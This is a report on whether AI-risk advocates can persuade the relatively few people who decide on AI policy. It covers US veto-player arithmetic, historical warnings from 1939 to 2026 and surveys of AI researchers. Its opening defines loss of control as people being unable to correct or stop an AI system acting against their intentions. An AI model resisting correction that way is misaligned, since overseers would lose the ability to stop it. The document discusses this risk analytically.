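# Who has to be convinced about AI risk, and whether they can be reached directly

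## The question and how to count the people who decide

In this report, AI risk means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of a society or of humanity. This could happen through misuse, such as using a capable model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. It could also happen through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Worry about loss of control centres on superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly racing to build systems more capable than people in all areas, and they do not claim to know how to control one. In the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of CeSIA, a French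 think tank on AI safety, includes both facts among the five things they most want policymakers to know.

Researchers and others disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. In December 2022, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. That figure only summarizes opinions, but they are the opinions of people who work in the field.

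People who accept the risk still disagree about the remedy. Some want rules requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others want companies or governments to agree on a slower pace so that safety research can catch up, and still others want a ban on building superintelligence. The CeSIA essay describes Dean Ball, a US policy analyst, as taking superintelligence fairly seriously, yet he prefers light regulation because he expects hasty rules to lock in a bad approach. A meeting may therefore convince a minister of the danger without changing the minister's vote.

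Advocates of any of these remedies can try direct persuasion, which means meeting, briefing or writing to the people who decide and those around them. They can also run a public campaign to change voters' views so that the people in charge follow. Some advocates hold that direct persuasion should come first because so few people decide. The CeSIA essay puts the number at roughly 100 to 1,000. That is a practitioner's rough judgement, and the essay warns that its author runs an organisation that does this kind of work.

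One argument for approaching a few decision-makers instead of the public is speed. *Should AI safety be a mass movement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that lobbying policymakers takes less time than changing public opinion, and that a narrow audience makes it easier to keep the issue out of party politics. Its examples are biological weapons and asteroid impacts, which officials handle without public demand. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), adds that useful policy requests keep changing as the technology does. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its central demand would have been unworkable by the time he wrote. Experts can revise their requests between meetings more easily than a movement can, because a movement risks splitting when it changes its demands.

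The opposing view is that politicians need an incentive. The LessWrong post concedes that this objection has some force, since people have been trying to persuade policymakers for some time and have not got far enough. Even Leicht credits existing public opposition with helping to defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, though he objects to manufacturing more of it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces the preference for focusing on a few people to the field's founders, who thought a small group of very clever people could solve the problem quietly, without anyone's permission.

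The case for direct persuasion assumes that a small group makes the decisions, that advocates can reach its members, and that convincing them changes what they do. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. If dozens of companies in several countries can train a dangerous model, the group is not small. A head of state may make a decision alone but never agree to meet advocates. A legislator may meet them, agree with them and still vote as before.

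### Who takes which decision

A decider is a person whose own vote, signature or order changes what is built or what is law. A gatekeeper has no formal say in the decision but controls what reaches a decider. Who fills each role depends on the decision.

| Decision | Typical deciders | Typical gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Chief executive and board of a frontier developer | Research leads, finance staff |
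| Releasing it | Chief executive and senior managers | Safety testers, company lawyers |
| Supplying chips and money | Heads of chip makers, cloud companies and funds; officials who license exports | Analysts, trade advisers |
| Passing a law | Legislators; a president or governor | Aides, committee staff |
| Enforcing it | Ministers, agency heads, judges | Civil servants, technical inspectors |
| Signing a treaty | Heads of government; legislators who ratify | Diplomats, security advisers |

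Lists of influential people are a poor substitute for counting the people who decide. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that unelected officials, corporate executives and industry leaders make many of the key decisions about AI. Its sample was the 100 people *Time* magazine named as most influential in the field in 2023. A third of them held top executive posts, but 19% came from academia and 11% from the arts, so the list includes people, such as novelists, who cannot halt a training run. The comparison group, 330 people representative of the US population and with no such decisions to make, feared AI getting out of control, while the influential 100 emphasized regulation.

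The number of people who have to be convinced also depends on what an advocate wants done. A chief executive can halt their own company's training run, but its competitors carry on. An industry-wide pause needs every frontier developer to agree, because any one that refuses can undo it.

### Veto players and winning coalitions

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before the status quo, the policy already in force, can change. The House of Representatives, the Senate and the president are the three veto players in US legislation. Change gets harder as the number of veto players rises and as their preferences move apart.

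Counting offices can mislead, though. Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" if their preferences lie between those of two others. Such a player adds no obstacle, because any change that suits both of the others also suits the one in the middle. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority still signs laws but has little independent power to block them.

Two of the three American veto players are groups with many members, so the question is how many of those members have to say yes. The minimum winning coalition is the smallest set of deciders whose agreement is enough to make a change. William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in 1962 that politicians form coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra partner must be given something in return. This prediction holds only under narrow conditions, including good information about how others will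 vote, and real coalitions are often larger. The minimum winning coalition is still useful as a lower bound on how many people must agree.

Take a US federal law. The House has 435 members, so a majority is 218. The Senate passes bills by simple majority too, but its rules let senators prolong debate indefinitely, the tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Then the president signs:

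218 + 60 + 1 = 279 people.

If the president refuses, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of each chamber:

290 + 67 = 357 people.

The president's signature therefore takes the place of 79 legislators, since 278 are enough with it and 357 are needed without it.

These figures assume that every seat is filled and every member votes. Absences lower the threshold in the House, where a majority of those voting is enough, but not in the Senate, where the 60 votes are a share of the whole membership. An absent senator therefore has the same effect as one who votes against ending debate. Certain budget bills are exempt from the filibuster, but the exemption covers taxes and spending, so a rule on testing AI models would be hard to pass this way. For most significant laws, reaching 60 votes means finding support in both parties, in proportions that depend on how many seats each party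 holds in the incoming Congress.

Fewer Americans have to agree to a treaty than to a statute. A treaty requires the president and two-thirds of the senators present, at most 68 people. It also requires at least one foreign government.

Some of the 279 people who must agree may do so already. Suppose 190 representatives, 45 senators and the president already favour a bill. The advocates then need 28 more representatives and 15 more senators, 43 people in all. Tsebelis uses the term "pivot" for a member whose vote makes or breaks the majority. Direct persuasion looks most promising when a bill is close to having the votes it needs and the advocates know who the pivots are. For a new issue with few committed supporters, 279 is the better estimate of how many people they have to persuade.

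Stopping a law takes far fewer people. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader can each keep a bill off the floor of their chamber alone, and the president can veto it. But 218 representatives can sign a petition that forces a vote past the Speaker, senators can in principle outvote their leader on what to take up, and Congress can override a veto. Each of these requires a large coalition, often one that includes members willing to defy the head of their own party. Groups of ordinary members can also block a bill. Tsebelis puts the minority needed in the Senate at 40, although it takes 41 to deny a bill 60 votes. To protect a veto from an override, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough.

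Passing a law therefore requires hundreds of people, while a single person may be able to stop it. This favours opponents of new restrictions on AI, who can concentrate on one office. Safety advocates have the same advantage when they want to keep an existing rule. A state law on AI stays in force unless Congress or a court displaces it, so one well-placed sceptic of the federal bill is enough to protect it from Congress. Tsebelis argues more generally that whether people like an obstructive system depends on whether they like the policy it preserves.

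A player who drafts a bill that the others can only accept or reject has an advantage, because the drafter can choose the version closest to his or her own wishes that the others would still tolerate. In Washington that drafter is Congress. Tsebelis gives the example of the health plan from President Clinton's first term, which took two years to prepare. Several congressional committees then made so many contradictory changes that the plan collapsed. In a parliamentary system the government usually controls the agenda, and a single party with a stable majority is the only veto player. In that case a bill may need the agreement of only the prime minister and a few colleagues, though hundreds of other legislators formally vote on it.

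### Gatekeepers and the number to reach

These counts exclude staff. A member of Congress seldom reads a technical paper on AI. Instead, an aide reads it, or just the first page, and decides whether to tell the member about it. Advisers draft briefings, diary secretaries choose meetings, and committee clerks help pick witnesses. If each of the 279 deciders had only one such person, the number of people to reach would double to 558, and most deciders have more than one.

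Access is also scarce, and others compete for it. The CeSIA essay cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, of 97 meetings that senior European Commission figures held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A single meeting also accomplishes little. The essay says to expect "almost nothing" from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities, and recommends that several independent people bring the same message repeatedly. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. The experiment involved members of the public, so the comparison with political staff is loose, but the advice does not depend on it.

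Gatekeepers can also save work. An adviser whom several ministers trust may pass an argument on to all of them, and legislators often adopt a position because a respected colleague already holds it, which political scientists call cue-taking. In such cases, fewer people may need a long conversation than end up voting yes.

### Belief, salience and action

An advocate may convince a decider that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the decider may still rank it below inflation, immigration and the next election. Salience is the weight a person gives an issue relative to others, as distinct from which side they take. Polls show a similar gap between belief and salience among the public. In YouGov's polls, the share of people who expected AI to affect society for the worse rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but only about 1% named AI when Gallup asked an open-ended question about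 the country's most important problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a preprint that favours mobilising at least part of the public, credits films such as *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, with raising the salience of their subjects. A private briefing also has to raise salience, and with a decider who is already busy.

People who are convinced of the risk may not act on it, or may act in ways that make it worse. Grace observes that people are often intellectually convinced without having changed their behaviour, and thinks it would not be hard to help them act. But she also notes that many people from AI safety went on to build more capable AI, some as heads of companies. Transformer reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) spread concern about the danger but also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

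A small game in Grace's essay shows how this can happen without anyone being irrational or insincere. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone also takes ten units from the other unless there is a disaster. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of −1 and holding back is worth 0, so it is better to hold back. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10, so it is better to build. The payoffs are invented, as Grace stresses, and a high enough chance of disaster would make building a mistake whatever the rival did. With these numbers, however, a player who fully accepts the 50% risk still builds if he expects the other to build, so convincing him of the danger won't stop him until he also has reason to think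 his rival will hold back.

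## Earlier warnings that scientists took straight to those in charge, 1939 to 2024

The most famous warning that scientists have taken to a head of state led President Roosevelt to start work on the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried that Germany would use a chain reaction in uranium to make such a bomb. He had no way of reaching Roosevelt himself, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter, dated August, and found a messenger in Alexander Sachs, an economist who had served in Roosevelt's administration and still advised him.

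Sachs took more than two months to deliver the letter. War broke out in Europe on 1 September, leaving Roosevelt little time to discuss physics. Sachs also feared that the White House might overlook or misunderstand the letter, so he held it until he had an appointment (Library of Congress, 2020). On 11 October he read it aloud to the president and added his own remarks about what the research could mean in German hands. In the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", then called in his aide and told him that this required action.

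Roosevelt's initial action was modest. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, wrote eight days later that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy. In November the board recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, and the government's first outlay was $6,000. Einstein sent more information through Sachs in March 1940. Roosevelt responded by arranging another meeting, according to a copy of his reply in the UC San Diego Library.

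The large American programme came only after a British report. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a panel of physicists working for the British government, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The chairman of the American committee locked his copy in a safe, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt, who approved a far bigger effort. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the American committees had been so secret from one another that they made little progress, and British conviction turned their work into "a major enterprise".

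The Nuclear Museum still calls the Einstein letter vital, and the letter did put uranium on the government's agenda. But Roosevelt had accepted the danger for two years before he funded a serious programme, and in the meantime he had received an estimate from people he trusted that a bomb could be built. Sachs had to convince one man, who already wanted to stay ahead of Germany and could say yes by setting up a committee. Einstein and Szilard also wanted the government to speed up, whereas the more than 1,300 computer scientists who deliberately echoed their letter in 2026 were calling for a slowdown, as Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Roosevelt reasoned like the player in Grace's game who builds because he expects his rival to build.

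### Bohr in 1944 and Szilard in 1945

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, made the much harder request that Roosevelt and Churchill tell Stalin about the bomb project before anyone used a bomb. He expected an arms race if the Soviet Union learned of it by surprise, and thought early openness might make international control possible. Only Roosevelt and Churchill had to agree, and Bohr met each of them in person.

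Churchill met Bohr in London in May 1944, and the conversation went so badly that Bohr left without making his case. A few days later he wrote to Churchill, reporting on the progress of the American work and warning that the new weapons could bring competition between countries (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). Roosevelt was friendly when he met Bohr in August. According to johnw's newsletter essay *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, the president mused that Stalin might be enough of a realist to cooperate, and promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill the following month.

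The two leaders met in September at Quebec and then at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate. *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), a short record of what they agreed there, states that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". It also calls for inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

Bohr reached both Roosevelt and Churchill, but they already wanted the opposite of what he proposed. By August 1943 they had agreed three times that the United States would share its atomic research with Britain and nobody else, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Bohr was asking them to give up a monopoly. It was worth less than they thought, because Soviet spies had penetrated the project. Roosevelt knew about the spies by September 1943 but still chose to protect the monopoly. The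 two leaders also kept their decision so secret that hardly anyone could have argued against it. After Roosevelt died, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to an official note to the agreement's text.

Szilard then tried to repeat his success of 1939. Einstein wrote him another introduction to Roosevelt in March 1945, but Roosevelt died in April before Szilard could meet him. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard later recalled Byrnes asking how Congress would react if the government had spent $2 billion on a bomb and had nothing to show for it. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues on the project signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had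 refused them.

The petition went up through official channels to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Groves held it until 1 August. It then went to the office of the secretary of war, and Truman never saw it. Szilard's 1939 warning had gone through a supporter who waited weeks for the right moment, but the 1945 petition had to pass through a man whose own work it might have shelved. A better messenger probably would not have changed the outcome, because Truman wanted a quick end to the war and granting the petition would have meant risking a longer one.

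### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

In 1963, six years before Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the argument that he thought would end it. While he was touring Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory, as a summer consultant to the government's arms control agency, a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States, one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, had every reason to stop a cheap substitute from spreading. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls thinking that he had to reach "only one person", the president. He wrote papers, but the president's national security staff said they were too busy, and little happened.

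Meselson's friend Henry Kissinger had an office next to his laboratory at Harvard, and the two often ate lunch at the same kitchen. After Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser, the friends ran into each other at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's issue. Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also lobbied congressional aides, who were easier to see than their bosses and were always looking for material to bring them. Meselson was 94 when he told this story, and he places Ronald Reagan in a dispute of the Nixon years, so the details need some caution. However, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) confirms that Meselson supplied Kissinger with studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use.

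Meselson was far from alone, and his private papers for Kissinger reached a government that already had a political reason to read them. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had requested the formal review in April 1969 because he expected mounting criticism of the programmes. According to Wampler, the administration urgently wanted to answer public anger, which the Vietnam War had fed. Nixon's science advisers had separately recommended renouncing the weapons. Meselson had also earlier persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

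They also reached a government that didn't much want the weapons. In October 1969 National Security Council staff summarised the review, which found that germs were unreliable, hard to control and slow to act, and that an attack might go undetected too long for a timely reply in kind. Lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Stocks decayed, and replacing the wheat rust alone, a crop-killing fungus, cost $800,000 a year. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed keeping a full capability. The Defense Department itself recommended research for defence only.

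On 25 November, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon renounced all biological warfare, ordered plans for disposing of the stocks and limited research to defence. In the same memorandum, he promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, but kept them for retaliation. The promise did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Both decisions followed the same review. Nixon's officials considered biological weapons useless but chemical weapons useful. The military held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents and believed that replying in kind to a chemical attack would force Soviet troops to fight in the same masks and heavy clothing as American troops.

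Meselson had more chance to influence policy on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. They fell between chemical and biological weapons, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them. Kissinger proposed banning only toxins made from organisms, which would have left chemists free to make the same substances. Meselson wrote a memo arguing for a complete ban, which Nixon chose in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that the president had cared only about the section on Nixon's authority and credibility. In that section, Meselson had borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger added, in cruder words, that nobody cared about toxins anyway. The memo probably did change the result, but by appealing to Nixon's concern for his reputation on a matter where he had little to lose.

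Convincing one president did not make everyone else comply. Congressional hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of the ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but continued a large secret programme. Wampler thinks it probably did so partly because it suspected the Americans of cheating.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974 to 1975

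In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance would escape from a laboratory. The people giving this warning did the work themselves. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met seven colleagues to discuss the problem, and that July they published an open letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off the most dangerous experiments until an international meeting could assess them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

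About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under containment matched to its danger. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. The conference report, in the National Library of Medicine collection, describes "virtually unanimous acceptance" of containment as a principle. But in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and that the group started on guidelines only when lawyers brought up liability.

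The vote at the Asilomar conference was not binding, so the funder, NIH, mattered as much as the agreement. The government had created the NIH committee in October 1974. It first met on 26 February 1975, immediately after the conference, and, according to a record at the National Library of Medicine, recommended using the conference's proposals. NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. A university laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants, which gave the rules more force than peer pressure alone.

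Biologists put off certain experiments for about seven months. The delay mattered to ambitious young researchers racing to publish, but it did not threaten anyone's sales. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) reported that the new methods still had no practical application. The participants wanted to return to their research without an accident or a lawsuit, and the agreement let them do that.

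*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early cloning experiment raised fears for public health and also encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech was founded in 1976. The NIH guidelines were the most binding part of the Asilomar settlement, but they had no legal force for firms that took no federal money. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry, but none became law. Companies generally said they would comply voluntarily.

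### Mirror bacteria, 2019 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite versions. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so such a microbe might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their defences. Natural predators might also be unable to eat it.

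In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest projects to the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria was a favourite. The foundation then gave researchers $3 million to pursue the idea. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, was at the meeting. He told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool, and recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

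The doubts began elsewhere. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror cells. At a restaurant near Washington in February 2022, Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists Relman then asked. By late 2023 a larger group was trying systematically to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, failed to refute it and changed her mind. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited his institute and explained the arguments on both sides.

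In December 2024, 38 authors published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Warn of an Unprecedented Risk From Synthetic Mirror Life* reported. A 299-page technical report accompanied it. The authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In the months before publication, they had briefed the White House, American science funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, and had reached the Chinese government indirectly. This was the kind of direct persuasion favoured by people who want to focus on a small audience, but the group put most of its effort into persuading colleagues and turned to officials last, when the leading researchers in the field already agreed.

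Funders were the first to act. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists several American funders with similar policies. UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make them is growing. None of these measures is legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps that could lead to government action. James Smith, who leads the nonprofit that grew out of the warning, told Ornes that it is still unclear who would enforce any rules.

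Researchers have given up almost nothing by stopping so far. They once hoped to use mirror cells to make mirror-image drugs, but advances in chemistry have made the cells unnecessary for that, according to Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author of the warning, in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a minor subfield with little funding, decades from its goal. Scientists agree less about stopping research that could be useful. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop them because they might make medicines more efficiently, and he thinks a living mirror organism is far out of reach.

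Others doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly against natural ones. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* reports a poll of professionals in which 27% favoured prohibiting research aimed at making mirror organisms, 31% were against and 42% were unsure. Many more, 80%, said governments should already be considering rules.

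### Persuasion or a low price

People had little to lose by heeding the successful warnings, but that cannot explain why the warnings succeeded when they did. Biological weapons were already a poor military tool in 1963, and Meselson already had his argument then. Mirror bacteria promised little in 2019, yet a roomful of specialists still wanted to make them. Somebody had to put the case to people who could act on it. When those people had a lot to lose, though, even excellent access achieved nothing. Bohr failed to persuade Roosevelt despite talking with him face to face, while Meselson succeeded without ever meeting Nixon.

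The two explanations also overlap, because Meselson's case was largely about how little the country would lose by giving up the weapon. He told officials that their country would be safer without it. Bohr likewise argued that the monopoly would not last, but he could not convince Churchill. An advocate can therefore sometimes succeed by showing a decision-maker that restraint means giving up less than it seems to. A handful of famous cases cannot show how often this works, since historians have little reason to record the letters that an aide threw away.

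Restraint has a large, obvious cost for a company that trains frontier models. An army could give up anthrax and still do its job, but a frontier developer that stops training better models gives up the product its customers and investors are paying for. The same gains in ability that make a model more dangerous often make it more valuable, so there may be no equivalent of Nixon's line between useless and useful weapons. Narrow requests come closest to the precedents. For example, a developer can stop its model from helping to design a pathogen and lose very little revenue.

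AI also has no equivalent of the NIH. Asilomar's rules held because that one public agency funded much of the research, and a few foundations and agencies can cut off funding for mirror biology. Frontier AI developers raise capital from investors who expect a return, and if one investor refuses on safety grounds, another can buy the same shares.

Companies sometimes cooperate with restrictions. Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help negotiate the treaty banning chemical weapons, because the chemical industry wanted a better public image and the companies wanted to make sure the treaty did no real harm to their business. The drug makers' trade association assumed that factory inspections under the biological weapons treaty would hurt its members. Meselson says the head of Merck told him that he would have welcomed inspections, and that the association had never asked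 him. By then the United States had pulled out of the talks, giving the protection of confidential business information as one of its reasons.

In 1969 no industry depended on selling anthrax, so Kissinger did not have to weigh Meselson's papers against calls from chief executives. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the US cybersecurity agency until June 2026, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives now phone the president when they hear of a possible policy they dislike, and that officials then change or drop the policy.

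## Persuading the researchers who build AI

An advocate who can't get a meeting with a chief executive can still approach the company's researchers. A frontier developer can't train a better model without them, and many publish papers, go to conferences and answer email.

In 2022 Logan Riggs and other AI safety advocates proposed recruiting capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more capable, into safety research one at a time until somebody had worked out how to make advanced AI do what its makers intend. Each recruit would mentor newcomers, and the movement would try to make safety the more prestigious career. Riggs wanted to write down the best arguments and the usual objections, practise on people with less influence, and only then approach the leading researchers.

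He thought the task was manageable because a few companies and top universities made about 80% of the progress, and fewer than 1,000 people were pushing general capabilities. Both figures were his guesses. One critic pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019, and that counting engineers would bring the total into the hundreds of thousands. But the critic agreed that far fewer people were making significant progress towards AI that matches humans in every area.

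Riggs's figure is probably too low for 2026. The developers xAI and DeepSeek did not exist when he made it, and Google alone listed more than 3,000 authors on its 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models. Many of them worked on testing, data or computing infrastructure, so fewer were pushing general capabilities. Frontier developers do not publish a count of that smaller group, but a few thousand across the industry seems a more realistic guess, which is still few enough to approach individually. Riggs also suggested persuading the people who set the research direction, who are fewer still.

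The critic mainly objected that researchers had good reasons to stay in capabilities work, which paid well, carried status and was fun. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without accepting them. Safety research also had little room for newcomers. Riggs himself mentioned a training programme that took about 30 of 500 applicants. And researchers could find an organised effort to persuade them strange or even unethical.

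The critic also expected recruitment to help mostly by adding people to safety research, and little by taking them away from capabilities research. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and 100 switch from capabilities to safety. Safety research doubles in size, while capabilities research shrinks by 1%. But if only 1,000 people matter for capabilities, and the 100 who switch are among them, capabilities research loses 10% of the people who matter. Recruitment therefore slows AI much more if Riggs was right about how few people matter.

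### What researchers already believe

AI Impacts, the project that Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave people permanently and severely disempowered. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words rather than with probabilities.

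| Survey | When people answered | Responses | Share of those invited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | 3.4% named existential risk |

AI Impacts gives different people different versions of its question. The 2023 result in the table comes from the 1,321 people who saw the version described above, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 2024 result comes from 1,489 answers, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median doubled between the two surveys, but researchers may not have become twice as worried, because a smaller share of them replied in 2024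 and one version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts got no answer from 85% of the researchers it contacted in 2023, an obvious weakness of its survey. About 40% of those who did answer put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, the safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. For example, if 180 of 1,000 invited researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the rest do, the survey gets 54 replies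 from worried researchers and 82 from others. About 40% of respondents would then be worried, compared with 18% of everyone invited.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored her invitation to take the survey said that such surveys probably attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

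Grace answers the first complaint in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined because they feared extinction. Dietterich's objection is harder to answer, and Grace calls the numbers rough estimates.

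O'Donovan's survey seems to show the opposite. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%) than existential risk, though another 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, because they think this hides how uncertain and divided the field is.

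The survey's own sample has problems. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. AI Impacts complains that the analysis left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The survey team also acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

The two sets of results are compatible, because asking for a single worry shows only what concerns a researcher most. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. If many researchers think this way, advocates may not need to introduce them to the idea that AI could be catastrophic, and the harder job is to move that risk up their list of concerns.

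None of these surveys reports separately on the people who build the most advanced AI. In O'Donovan's sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer, with interviews of 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities. Twenty-five interviews are too few to give a reliable percentage for the industry, but they suggest that the people closest to the work are not the least worried group.

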